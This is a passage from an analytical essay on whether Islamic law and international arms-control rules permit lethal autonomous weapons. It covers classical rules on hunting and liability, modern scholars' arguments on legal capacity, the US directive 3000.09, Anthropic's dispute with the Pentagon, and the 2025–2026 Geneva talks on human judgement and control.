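Jurists disagreed about whether the meat is lawful when a dog catches a different animal from the one its master sent it after. Most allowed it, but the *Hidaya* reports that Malik forbade it because nobody had sent the dog after that animal. The *Hidaya* also allows the catch of a trained cheetah that lies in wait before it attacks, because waiting is part of how a cheetah hunts. Stopping to rest, however, would break the connection with the hunter's command.

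The rules on hunting with dogs determine whether a Muslim may eat the meat. If the dog kills a shepherd, the rules on harm by animals determine who pays, so a valid release does not free the hunter from liability.

### The killing of the Banu Jadhima

In 630, shortly after taking Mecca, the Prophet sent Khalid ibn al-Walid with a few hundred men to invite a tribe called the Banu Jadhima to accept Islam. The best-known account, in Parallel Quran's *Sahih al-Bukhari 4152*, comes from Ibn Umar, who was there. The tribesmen did not manage to say "we have accepted Islam" and kept repeating a word that meant they had left their old religion. Khalid killed some of them and captured others, giving each of his men a prisoner. Later he ordered his men to kill their prisoners. Ibn Umar refused and said that none of his companions would do it either. When the Prophet heard, he raised his hands and twice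 declared before God that he had no part in what Khalid had done.

The report in al-Bukhari does not mention compensation, but other accounts, both Sunni and Shia, do. The Prophet sent his cousin Ali to the tribe with money. Islam Compass' *Expedition Of Khalid Ibn Al-Walid To Banu Jadhimah* says that Ali paid blood money to the relatives of the dead, paid for destroyed property, and left the remaining money with the tribe. A Shia report on the website Thaqalayn adds that he gave a servant to every woman who had miscarried.

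The law classifies the killings by Khalid's intent. If he honestly took the tribesmen's words for defiance, he killed by mistake, and blood money was the right remedy. Al Islam's *Friday Sermon delivered at Masjid Mubarak, Islamabad, Tilford, UK* (2025), from the Ahmadiyya community, says that the Prophet was displeased with Khalid's haste, which is consistent with a mistake. But Shiavault's *Biography of Imam `Alī Ibn Abī-Tālib* cites the historian al-Ya'qubi, who reports that another companion accused Khalid of avenging an uncle. If the accusation was true, the killings were deliberate, and the families could have demanded his death.

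The order to kill the prisoners is harder to excuse than the first killings, since by then Khalid had had time to ask what they had meant. He nevertheless kept his position as a commander. In a different case, recorded on Alim, a Muslim had killed a man, and the Prophet offered blood money to the man's family, who at first refused it because they wanted vengeance. The accounts of the Banu Jadhima do not record whether Ali gave the families the choice to refuse blood money.

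Under the rule about direct doers, the soldiers who killed their prisoners could not simply blame Khalid, because they were adults who understood the order and Ibn Umar had shown that they could refuse it. Yet neither they nor Khalid's relatives paid. According to Shiavault, the money came from funds received from Yemen, so the community's leader paid for killings he had neither ordered nor approved.

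Under Qur'an 4:92, an enemy people would have had no claim to blood money, so by paying it Muhammad was either treating the Banu Jadhima as Muslims, despite the words they had used, or giving more than the law required.

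## Islamic legal arguments about autonomous weapons

Classical jurists never had to consider weapons that choose their own targets, so modern scholars argue from the rules on arrows, catapults, children and animals. Muhammad and Rahmani (2026) make the fullest such argument in *Autonomous Weapons without Responsibility*. Taj Muhammad teaches law at Bahria University in Islamabad, and Zia Ullah Rahmani advises the ICRC in Pakistan on Islamic law. They conclude that Islamic law forbids attacking with autonomous weapons but may allow armies to build them and use them in defence. This is stricter than the ICRC's position, which would leave some autonomous attacks on tanks and warships lawful.

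### A killer without legal capacity

Jurists distinguish two kinds of legal capacity, or *ahliyya*. The first is the capacity to have rights and obligations, which is all a newborn needs to inherit property. The second is the capacity to act, which requires reason and will. A person needs it to make a contract or face punishment for a crime.

Muhammad and Rahmani argue that an autonomous weapon has no reason or will, so it cannot form an intention, choose to hold back, or repent. A killing therefore cannot be attributed to the weapon, and the rules on retaliation, blood money and sin have no one to apply to. They call this a "responsibility gap", as secular philosophers do. In their view, the gap makes an attack by such a weapon unlawful from the start, because Islamic law requires whoever takes military action to be known and accountable.

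Majid (2025), in *Manufacturing of fully autonomous weapons and their use in the war*, bases a similar argument on particular duties. Ghulam Majid is a mufti and a research officer at the Council of Islamic Ideology, which advises Pakistan's parliament on whether laws conform to Islam. He takes his cases from al-Shaybani's book on war. In one, an archer's bowstring snaps and the arrow flies back and kills a Muslim in his own ranks. The archer's male relatives owe blood money, and the archer owes an expiation, which is to free a slave or fast for two months. A robot has no relatives to pay the blood money, and it cannot free a slave or fast.

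In another case, the enemy has forced a Muslim to march with them, and an attacker who knows this deliberately kills him. Strict analogy would call for the attacker's death, but the jurists decided he should pay blood money from his own property. Majid asks how a robot could tell that the man was a Muslim or was there against his will, let alone pay the blood money.

Hardly any Muslim scholars dispute that machines lack capacity. Ashaari, Subri and colleagues (2026), in *A Jurisprudential Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Islam*, reviewed 33 papers on AI from the May 2025 session of the International Islamic Fiqh Academy in Doha. The academy, part of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, brings together jurists from many countries to reason jointly about new questions. All eight papers that dealt mainly with capacity agreed that AI is not a *mukallaf*. In one of them, the Malaysian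 scholar Muhammad Akram Laldin left open whether AI might have a limited capacity for rights and obligations, or even some capacity to act, but still held the people who make, own and use the system responsible.

### Is the weapon a tool or an actor?

An arrow has no legal capacity either, and jurists did not forbid archers to shoot. Muhammad and Rahmani try to distinguish autonomous weapons from simpler ones by explaining that a bullet, or a boulder rolling down a mountain, is beyond anyone's control once released but is not autonomous, because it decides nothing. This suggests that an autonomous weapon is unlawful because it makes decisions. But their argument from Islamic law describes the weapon as a "non-sentient instrument devoid of intent and will", which is equally true of a bullet.

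If the weapon is an instrument, the killing belongs to the person who used it, and that person has legal capacity, so there is no gap in responsibility. If the weapon is an actor, the commander might escape liability under the rule that the direct doer is liable before anyone who caused the act indirectly. But many jurists do not apply that rule to protect a man who uses a small child to kill, because the child lacks capacity. By this reasoning, a machine's lack of capacity is a reason to hold the commander responsible.

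Majid's example of the archer also counts against his conclusion. The archer did not choose to break the string, yet he owes an expiation and his relatives owe blood money. A commander whose munition malfunctions can also perform the expiation by fasting for two months.

*Autonomous Warfare and Moral Dilemmas* (Saputra and Daipon, 2026), an article from Indonesia, treats AI as a tool however advanced it becomes, so blaming it would be like blaming a rock or the wind. Sin and liability fall on the engineers, military planners and political leaders, depending on what each knew and intended and how close they were to the result. Saputra and Daipon compare them to someone who sets a trap, who is liable even if the victim dies much later. A developer who knew that the software could mistake civilians for targets and left out safeguards would be negligent. Someone who uses a weapon where harm is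 likely could be guilty of quasi-deliberate killing, even if he did not want anyone harmed. In the earlier ambulance example, the official who left the warning out of the manual would probably bear some of the guilt, though he was nowhere near the battlefield.

The Doha papers on compensation take the same approach. Under several, the manufacturer pays if the system was defective and the user pays if he was careless. Two compare the owner or operator of an AI system to a rider, who is liable for the harm his animal does.

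The comparison with animals also shows when the capacity argument has some force. Under the *Hidaya*, a man's liability for an animal he sends forward ends if it turns aside of its own accord. If a munition attacked something its commander had not sent it to attack and could not have foreseen, she might claim the same exemption, and then perhaps nobody would answer for the death. The argument is therefore much stronger against weapons that leave their mission or keep learning after launch than against a weapon that does what its user sent it to do. Muhammad and Rahmani would still require an accountable actor, but they cite no jurist for that condition, and a commander who answers for the launch would seem to meet it.

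AI's lack of capacity doesn't stop people from using it for other purposes. *A Shariah Analysis on Artificial Intelligence and Its Adoption*, a study of Islamic finance, finds that banks may use AI to support their decisions, and holds people or legal entities responsible for any transactions it carries out autonomously. Killing is far more serious and can't be undone, whereas a payment can often be reversed. An objection on those grounds needs a separate argument, because it concerns what the weapon does rather than its lack of capacity.

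### Fighting as worship

Muhammad and Rahmani's other main argument is that a machine cannot engage in *jihad*, their term for justified armed conflict as a religious act. They hold that jihad is worship, which is valid only with a sincere intention to draw nearer to God. Only a *mukallaf* can form that intention, and they say a *mukallaf* must have reason, be mature and be a Muslim. A machine meets none of these conditions, and they infer that because its fighting cannot be jihad, Islamic law cannot accept it at all.

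It is doubtful that a machine's attack is unlawful just because a machine cannot take part in jihad. Saputra and Daipon also deny that a machine can do so, but they observe that a soldier who fights out of personal vengeance does not earn the reward of martyrdom, even if his actions serve a just cause. His shot at an enemy fighter may still be lawful. A machine's attack could likewise be lawful without having religious merit.

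If autonomous weapons were unlawful because they are not Muslim, the fighting of non-Muslim soldiers would be unlawful too. Pakistan's army includes Christians, whose fighting could not be jihad by this definition, but Muhammad and Rahmani do not suggest that it is unlawful.

The person who launches the weapon could also supply the intention. Muhammad and Rahmani quote a report in which God admits three people to Paradise for a single arrow: the one who makes it, the one who supplies it and the one who shoots it. The arrow itself needs no intention. Nor must the person's attention be continuous in every act of worship. Someone who resolves in the evening to fast, and then sleeps through much of the next day, has still fasted. Muhammad and Rahmani might object that an archer's intention lasts until his arrow lands, whereas a commander may be asleep when her munition strikes, but the example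 of fasting answers this.

Saputra and Daipon's worry about the people who use these weapons is more persuasive. They think jihad demands emotional and ethical presence, and that people who leave killing to machines may stop feeling its moral weight. This resembles the Catholic argument that whoever authorises a killing should have to face it, and the same reply about artillery applies.

### Limits from scripture and from treaties

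Muhammad and Rahmani find the principle of distinction in Qur'an 2:190, which tells believers to fight those who fight them. They hold that Islam also recognises proportionality and military necessity. Even if it did not, they argue, breaking the law of war would still be a religious wrong, because Muslims have joined the Geneva Conventions and Islamic law obliges them to keep their agreements.

Under this argument, a treaty on autonomous weapons would be religiously binding on the Muslim states that join it. The argument is weaker for states that don't join. The treaty rules on proportionality that Muhammad and Rahmani cite come mainly from Additional Protocol I, which Pakistan and Iran have signed but not ratified. Muhammad and Rahmani note that proportionality is also part of customary law, but a duty to keep agreements may not extend to rules that a state never agreed to in writing.

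The argument also depends on what machines can do. Muhammad and Rahmani say that only a human can judge whether a soldier on the ground is wounded or pretending, or whether an attack would cause disproportionate harm. Majid forbids any weapon that erases the distinction between combatants and non-combatants. Neither objection applies much to a weapon that attacks warships far from any civilian vessel, so neither can justify a ban on all autonomous attacks.

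### The aims of the law

Saputra and Daipon rely more on the aims of Islamic law than on particular rules. Jurists traditionally list five things the law protects: religion, life, intellect, lineage and property. A new practice that damages these is suspect even if no text mentions it.

Saputra and Daipon argue that autonomous weapons threaten life because biased data or enemy deception could make a machine repeat the same fatal mistake. They fear that people who leave moral decisions to software will lose the habit of making them, which damages the intellect. Leaders who risk no soldiers may start wars more readily and prolong them, which destroys families. Automated attacks could ruin infrastructure and livelihoods, and weapons beyond human control could break the limits that religion sets on war.

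They conclude that a weapon must be able to tell fighters from others and use proportionate force, under clear human oversight, and that someone must be answerable when it fails. They recommend caution but do not condemn the technology.

With this method, the answer can change with the evidence. If a machine wrongly killed six villagers where soldiers would have killed ten, the aim of protecting life would favour the machine, and the other aims would have to outweigh the four lives saved. Saputra and Daipon do not say how to make that comparison. They mention real failures and simulations but do not compare machines' error rates with soldiers'.

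### Building a weapon that nobody may use

Qur'an 8:60 commands believers to prepare whatever power they can to frighten God's enemies. The Prophet explained that "power" meant shooting. According to Muhammad and Rahmani, most commentators treat archery as an example and think the verse covers every effective weapon of every age. The Pakistani mufti Muhammad Shafi included bombs, tanks and submarines. Others read the Arabic word *min* as "some of" and conclude that the basic weapons needed to deter an enemy are enough.

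Muhammad and Rahmani infer that once autonomous weapons become common, some scholars would consider making them a collective duty, a duty of the whole community that some members can fulfil for the rest. They find a precedent in the jurist Yusuf al-Qaradawi, who held that Muslims must make even nuclear and biological weapons but may not use them, because these weapons cannot spare civilians.

Majid would forbid making autonomous weapons as well as using them. He argues that the Prophet named archery rather than the mangonel, a more powerful weapon that his own army had used against the town of Ta'if, because armies may use mangonels only in special circumstances. He infers that the command to prepare covers mangonels only secondarily and does not cover a weapon that nobody may ever use, so nobody may make such a weapon. He also quotes the Egyptian commentator al-Sha'rawi, who held that God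 commands strength to prevent war and not for aggression.

The Iranian scholars Khalife and Esma'iltabar are closer to Majid's position. In *The Proliferation of Autonomous Offensive Weapons in Islamic International Humanitarian Law*, they conclude that the Qur'an, the traditions and reason all forbid the spread of such weapons.

Majid's argument works only if the weapon has no lawful use. Muhammad and Rahmani allow some defensive uses. If they are right, Majid's rule would permit an army to build a gun that shoots down missiles.

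Their position would also weaken deterrence. Weapons frighten an enemy only if he thinks their owner might use them, so a state that openly renounced autonomous attacks would gain less from owning autonomous weapons. Muhammad and Rahmani want the United Nations and the ICRC to act before these weapons spread, by persuading states not to build them. If that fails and rivals acquire them, the usual reading of the verse would give Muslim states a reason to build their own.

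### Why allow defensive use?

Muhammad and Rahmani would let armies use autonomous weapons to protect civilians, soldiers and military installations. But a machine lacks legal capacity whether it is defending or attacking. An automatic gun that kills a passing shepherd while guarding a base cannot repent or pay blood money.

The exception is also inconsistent with the law of war. Under Additional Protocol I, using violence against an enemy counts as an attack even if the side that uses it is defending itself. A sentry gun that shoots at enemy soldiers is therefore attacking them, so the rules on distinction and proportionality apply in full.

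The exception makes more sense for weapons that shoot down missiles, because they normally kill no one. But then the important difference is between attacking objects and attacking people. An autonomous attack on an unoccupied radar station would be easier to defend than the use of an autonomous sentry gun.

Saputra and Daipon suggest that Muslim states might invoke necessity, which allows otherwise forbidden acts to prevent a grave harm. Some of the Doha papers apply this principle to humanlike robots. Two of them hold that making such robots is normally forbidden because it imitates God's creation, but would allow limited use in medicine, security and the military. This permission concerns the robot's appearance, so it doesn't settle whether a robot may choose whom to kill.

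Necessity is a good reason to let a gun fire automatically when missiles are seconds away, but a poor reason to leave one running for years on a quiet border. Necessity doesn't favour defence over attack, since classical jurists let armies besiege a fortress with mangonels when military necessity required it.

### Could intention at launch be enough?

Majid says classical jurists allowed attacks with stones or fire that might also kill women and children only if victory was impossible without such an attack and the soldiers intended to hit only fighters. Al-Sarakhsi explains that if enemies shield themselves with Muslim children, a soldier who shoots at the enemies and hits a child is not liable, because he did not aim at the child. Majid argues that only a human can intend to hit some people and not others, so a robot may never carry out these attacks.

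However, the intention in these texts belongs to the archer or the mangonel crew, not the projectile, which they could not call back. A commander could likewise launch a munition intending to hit only fighters.

The rules on hunting go further, because a dog makes some choices of its own after the hunter sends it. Similar rules for weapons would require an authorised commander, a deliberate launch, thorough testing and a way to abort. Most jurists allowed the meat even if the dog caught a different animal. By that reasoning, a commander might send a munition after any radar truck in an area. On Malik's stricter view, she would have to pick out a particular truck first.

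None of these modern works argues that intention at launch is enough. Saputra and Daipon, like the Doha papers, use the analogy with animals to decide who is liable, not whether the attack is permitted.

The hunting analogy should be applied carefully. A dog that catches the wrong hare does little harm because the hunter may lawfully take any hare, but a soldier may kill only some of the people a weapon might find. Majid's condition that victory is impossible by other means must also be true when the weapon strikes. A mangonel crew can see that the fortress is still holding out each time it releases a stone, whereas a commander whose munition has been searching for two hours may not know that the enemy has surrendered. Intention at launch is therefore a plausible justification for a quick attack on a known target, but a weak one for a long search.

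Majid also raises an argument in favour of autonomous weapons. In sura 105 of the Qur'an, flocks of birds destroy an invading army by dropping stones on it, without any human taking part. Someone might treat this as a precedent for using autonomous weapons. Majid leaves the argument unanswered, but a fairly simple reply is that the sura says God sent the birds, and an act of God does not show what a human commander is permitted to do.

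### How much human control each view requires

| View | What it forbids | Human control it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Muhammad and Rahmani | Autonomous attacks, but perhaps not defensive use | A person decides which target to hit |
| Majid | Making fully autonomous weapons or using them in any war | A person makes the attack and intends to hit only fighters |
| Saputra and Daipon | Uses that escape human judgement or leave nobody answerable | Clear oversight, with responsibility that others can trace |
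| Khalife and Esma'iltabar | The spread of autonomous offensive weapons | Enough that offensive weapons are not autonomous |
| Most of the Doha papers on capacity and liability | Treating AI as the bearer of legal responsibility | Enough that a person or institution answers for harm |

Muhammad and Rahmani's standard for attacks is close to the default that Amoroso and Tamburrini propose on secular grounds, under which a person must choose the target. A supervisor with only a veto would not meet it. Muhammad and Rahmani want a human involved because people can weigh harm and recognise who is out of the fight. An officer who approves a name after 20 seconds might formally meet their standard but would have no time to do either.

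Saputra and Daipon set a looser standard. They call human oversight "religiously mandatory" but do not say whether one person may oversee fifty munitions, or whether the overseer must approve each strike.

### No settled ruling

The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025) came from the same Doha session as the 33 papers. As *Faith & Technology* quotes it, "the default ruling" is that people may develop and use AI, subject to six conditions, the first of which is a lawful purpose. This general permission does not settle whether a weapon may select whom to kill.

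Fazal's *AI and Islamic Jurisprudence* describes a paper that Shawqi Allam, a former Grand Mufti of Egypt, gave at the Doha session. Allam allows muftis to use AI to research a fatwa, which is a non-binding legal opinion, but forbids them to delegate the fatwa itself to a robot. He argues that a robot cannot properly understand the particular case, and that rulings vary with time, place and custom. His successor, Nazeer Ayyad, said in August 2025 that AI raises questions about human moral responsibility.

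Allam's distinction would apply easily to targeting, where software could propose a target and a person could decide. The case for a human decision is arguably stronger there, since the target of a strike, unlike someone who asks for a fatwa, cannot choose to ignore the result. But Allam was not discussing targeting, and some of his reasons concern competence, which machines may acquire.

Islamic legal literature on autonomous weapons is new. Muhammad and Rahmani point out that leading modern books on the Islamic law of war do not discuss these weapons. In November 2025 CILE, a research centre at Hamad Bin Khalifa University in Qatar, was still introducing the subject to the public with a lecture, *AI Weapons and the Future of War Ethics* (2025). Saputra and Daipon say that they are offering a framework for jurists, not a fatwa, and Majid writes as an individual scholar in a journal. Khalife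 and Esma'iltabar acknowledge that nobody can claim a consensus, because jurists have left no explicit text on the question.

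## How states have written the requirement into rules

The United States was the first country to adopt a public policy on autonomous weapons. In November 2012 its Department of Defense issued directive 3000.09, which required designers to build such weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department revised the directive in January 2023 and kept the phrase. No treaty contains a comparable requirement. In September 2026, after more than ten years of talks in Geneva, governments agreed on a list of what an international instrument might contain, but some of the strictest limits had been dropped by then.

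### The American directive

The directive sets conditions for autonomous weapons. News reports have often described it as a ban, but the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, points out that it isn't one. Under the directive, a weapon must work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who is trying to defeat it. It must finish its attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, and if it can't, it must stop or request further input from its operator. If its software changes, for example through machine learning, the military must test it again.

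Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development begins and again before troops receive them. The directive exempts some supervised defensive weapons, such as guns that protect ships from missiles, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the approval when there is an urgent military need.

The directive does not specify how much judgement is "appropriate". American officials have explained that people can exercise this judgement by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it by hand. A commander who chooses the area, the time and the type of target for a munition may therefore satisfy the directive even if she does not know which particular target it will hit.

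The Congressional Research Service still described these conditions when it updated its briefing in March 2026. The Pentagon's January strategy, which called for AI agents throughout its operations, had not changed them by then. But the directive is internal policy, so the department can rewrite or withdraw it without asking Congress.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic, which makes Claude, wanted a limit that the Pentagon could not change by itself. It sought assurances that nobody would use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any such restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that limits its business with the military. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but said that current AI was not reliable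 enough for them. Better test results would answer this objection, but not Heyns's argument about dignity or the Pope's.

In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Neither court decided how much human control a weapon needs. The government has a reasonable case that elected officials, not a supplier, should set military policy. But the existing policy depends on an open-ended word and allows waivers, so Anthropic also had reason to ask for something firmer.

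### The Geneva draft of December 2025

States discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any party can block a decision. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). That wording allowed supporters and opponents of a treaty to work on the same text. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, wrote a draft and revised it over two and a half years. In September 2025, 42 states called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 supported using the group's work as a basis for negotiations.

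The December 2025 version called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This combined the Americans' term "judgement" with the campaigners' term "control", but "context-appropriate" had replaced "meaningful". The UN's disarmament office lists a side event during the final week of talks with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title (UNODA, 2026).

The GGE on LAWS draft listed five measures by which states should ensure this judgement and control:

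| Measure | What it would involve |
|---|---|
| Chain of command | A person assesses the legal obligations, with due regard for ethics |
| Predictable effects | Limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of strikes |
| Fixed mission | The weapon cannot significantly change its mission without human intervention |
| A way to stop | People can switch it off in time, or it disables or destroys itself |
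| Place and target | The weapon stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only "military objects" |

Taken literally, the last measure would have advised states not to target people with these weapons, because a soldier is not an object. That would have brought the draft close to the Red Cross's proposed ban on weapons that target people. But "military objects" is not the usual legal term, and some governments may have meant only to rule out attacks on civilian objects.

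The draft placed firmer duties on states after an attack than before one. States "should" ensure human judgement and control, but they "must" ensure that individuals are accountable and that possible violations are investigated. Its prohibitions added little to existing law, since they covered weapons that are indiscriminate by nature or whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited as that law already requires.

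### Control and human judgement

In the final week of talks, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, the chair proposed reversing the phrase to "control and human judgement". Israel supported the change because it thought people were apt to read the old phrase, as a single concept, to mean ongoing human control over the weapon. According to a United Nations transcript, Israel held that people can also exercise judgement through the weapon's design, its settings, the planning of the mission and the decision to activate it.

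The word order matters because "human" no longer clearly applies to "control". A timer that disables a munition after ten minutes controls it without any person acting at that moment. Britain welcomed the change partly because human mechanisms are only some of the controls an army may need, while Portugal insisted that control must be inherently human. Greece preferred the old word order but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

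Ireland proposed that people be able to act on their judgement throughout an operation. Singapore objected that this implied constant human control, which it said contradicts the idea of autonomy and cannot work in air defence, where an incoming missile leaves only seconds to respond. The Red Cross, taking a position between the two, said the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon but does require people to control its effects in a specific attack. A ship's crew could do that by choosing when and where to switch a gun on. This answers Singapore's air defence example, but it is much harder to control the effects of a munition that searches farmland for two hours.

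Delegates also disagreed about whether the measures were compulsory. Bangladesh complained that phrases such as "can limit" and "taking into account" risked turning essential safeguards into options. The Red Cross regarded the measures as a minimum, and said that Egypt had also opposed diluting them. Canada did not consider them existing or cumulative obligations. On its reading, a state could limit the area of an attack and omit another measure if circumstances seemed to allow it.

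By that week, the text no longer included the restriction to military objects. The Red Cross asked the group to restore an earlier provision that limited targets to those that are military by nature.

States also disagreed about which law the weapons must comply with. Panama and Bangladesh wanted the text to refer to international law in general, which would include human rights law. Israel wanted it to mention only the law of war, and Britain and Canada would accept an American formula. The agreed text, as In den Bosch later summarized it, refers to "international law applicable in armed conflict". Governments can still argue about how much human rights law that phrase includes.

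The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. In den Bosch presented it to a preparatory meeting as a "monumental result" that was nobody's preferred outcome, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria replied that the report fell well below expectations because a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and important paragraphs had disappeared. Human Rights Watch also finds, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), that the report does not fully reflect the progress made in the talks, but considers it a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

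### What a weapon is capable of

Paragraph 25 of the adopted report describes a lethal autonomous weapon as weapons and other technology that operate together and are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" in a way that kills, without intervention by an operator. Hours before the adoption, In den Bosch put on record the group's understanding that this description depends on what a system can do, not on what its makers designed it for or what it mainly does. The group had considered definitions based on purpose and had not adopted them.

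This prevents a manufacturer from avoiding the definition by calling a weapon defensive or saying it is meant only for empty vehicles. A ship's gun built to shoot down missiles would probably meet the definition, because it could also select and destroy an aircraft with a pilot inside.

According to a United Nations transcript, the chair also explained an exception for a "specific group of targets". The exception applies if the people planning the attack have picked out the group themselves, such as a particular enemy formation. If they specify only a class of targets and the weapon determines which ones to attack, the definition still covers the weapon. A munition sent to destroy four trucks that a drone has already found might therefore fall outside the definition, while one sent to look for any radar truck would fall inside it.

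In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari criticises the adopted wording. Earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with the weapon. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted, because the battery can fire without it. The adopted text requires only that the components operate together. In a modern network, one sensor may detect a target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it, and whichever launcher is nearest may fire, so the combination can change from one attack to the next. Sari points out that states might then have to legally review equipment that is not a weapon because it could contribute to an autonomous attack.

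A test of capability also leaves unclear how to classify weapons that lack an automatic mode but could easily be given one. If DevDroid's machine guns need only a software update to fire automatically, governments may disagree about whether they are capable of attacking by themselves.

The broad definition is an achievement for treaty supporters, but its value depends on the duties attached to it. If those duties are vague, the text will cover many weapons without changing how most of them are used.

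### Türkiye's conditions

Before joining the consensus, Türkiye stated that the references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards" beyond the existing law of war and do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Türkiye reads the word "must" in the text as restating duties a state already has. This reading matters because Türkiye, like the United States and Israel, has not joined Additional Protocol I.

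Türkiye's list of paragraphs containing "must" includes the one on legal reviews of new weapons. The December draft had said only that states "should" conduct these reviews. The list does not include paragraph 36, which contains the measure on weapons that change their own missions, but Türkiye said the list was not complete.

Türkiye tied the text to existing law, though one government's statement does not determine what the text means for the others. The Red Cross also derives the duty to control a weapon's effects from rules that already bind states, but it thinks those rules require much stricter limits than Türkiye thinks they do.

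### Two more years of talks

The convention's members met in November 2026 for a review conference, which takes place about every five years. Supporters of a treaty hoped the conference would start formal negotiations. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers prevented this. On 21 November the conference instead gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. States will not decide whether the instrument is binding until the drafting is finished.

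Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the compromise a "significant step forward". The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. In 2023, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross had jointly asked for a treaty by 2026, a deadline that states missed.

The new mandate improves on the old one because it requires the group to draft an instrument, not just list its possible elements. But leaving the legal form until last makes the drafting harder. A government that fears a binding treaty has reason to weaken the text in case it becomes one, and governments that want a treaty have less reason to compromise on a text that may end up as only a set of recommendations.

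### Where states stand

At the conference, the United States favoured voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and repeated that existing law is enough. Russia had told the preparatory meeting in September that human control is important for complying with the law, but that each state should choose the form that control takes. It also sees "big advantages" in autonomous weapons and no convincing reason for new restrictions. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) names Israel as another country whose opposition weakened the agreement.

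China welcomed the September report and supported further work on rules, provided that states agree on the mandate by consensus. Since 2018, China has said it supports a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defines them very narrowly as weapons that, among other things, cannot be stopped once started and can learn beyond what people expect. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so the ban would restrict China little.

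Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating one. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) contrasts this majority with the reluctance of countries that have the technology. A treaty without those countries could still stigmatise autonomous weapons, as the ban on anti-personnel mines stigmatised mines, but it would not bind the armies most likely to use autonomous weapons.

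Muslim-majority states hold different positions. Pakistan was the first state to call for a ban, at the UN Human Rights Council in 2013, and it submitted a proposal for a legal instrument in Geneva in 2023. Egypt also supports binding rules, but it has signed the convention without ratifying it, so it can speak in Geneva but cannot block a decision. Bangladesh was among the states that called in September for immediate negotiations. Türkiye opposes treating the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty.

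These positions reflect security interests as well as religion. The United States has carried out many drone strikes in Pakistan, which also faces a larger rival in India. Türkiye is a major exporter of armed drones.

In October 2026, 163 states also voted for a resolution about these weapons in the General Assembly's disarmament committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. In the committee's first such vote, in 2023, 164 states voted in favour. Mali, Niger, Russia, India and Belarus voted against that first resolution, and Iran, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates were among the eight that abstained. Such resolutions are not binding, and many governments that vote for them have not committed themselves to a treaty. But the Assembly decides by majority, so it could start negotiations that no single state could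 block. Russia told the preparatory meeting that discussing the subject in other forums would be counterproductive.

### Principles of humanity and public conscience

Some supporters of a ban find a legal basis for it in the Martens clause, which refers to "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". The Russian delegate Friedrich Martens proposed the clause in 1899, when governments meeting in The Hague could not agree on how to treat civilians who take up arms against an occupying army. Additional Protocol I repeats it, and so did the December 2025 draft.

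On a cautious reading, the Martens Clause means only that armies must still follow customary law where a treaty has a gap. It may also help lawyers interpret an unclear rule. Campaigners go further and treat humanity and public conscience as standards that a weapon can violate even if it breaks no other rule.

The International Court of Justice, in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, called the clause an effective way of dealing with rapid changes in military technology, but did not find nuclear weapons unlawful in every circumstance. Because widespread horror at nuclear weapons did not settle their legality, the clause is unlikely to forbid autonomous weapons by itself. Public feeling has had more effect when it has led governments to write a rule, as with the 1995 ban on blinding lasers.

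Opinion surveys give some evidence of what the public conscience might demand. In a 28-country poll that Ipsos conducted for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in late 2020, about three in five people opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons and about one in five supported it. Two thirds of the opponents said the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill, and about half said nobody would be accountable. In India, however, supporters outnumbered opponents.

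These answers depend on how pollsters ask the question. The political scientist Michael Horowitz found in 2016 that Americans were more willing to accept autonomous weapons if they believed the weapons would protect their troops better or that other countries were developing them. Someone who opposes "killer robots" in a poll may accept an automatic gun that shoots down missiles. The surveys show that many people are uneasy about machines that choose whom to kill, but not which limits people would want on time, area or targets.

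### What the agreed words would forbid

The commander's munition, which searches farmland beside a town for up to two hours, is a test of how much the agreed wording would change. The September definition covers it because she specifies only a class of targets and the munition picks the truck. She has limited the target to one type of radar, the search to two hours and the area to a strip of farmland. If the munition also destroys itself when it finds nothing and cannot change its mission, she could claim to have met every measure without being able to watch it or call it back.

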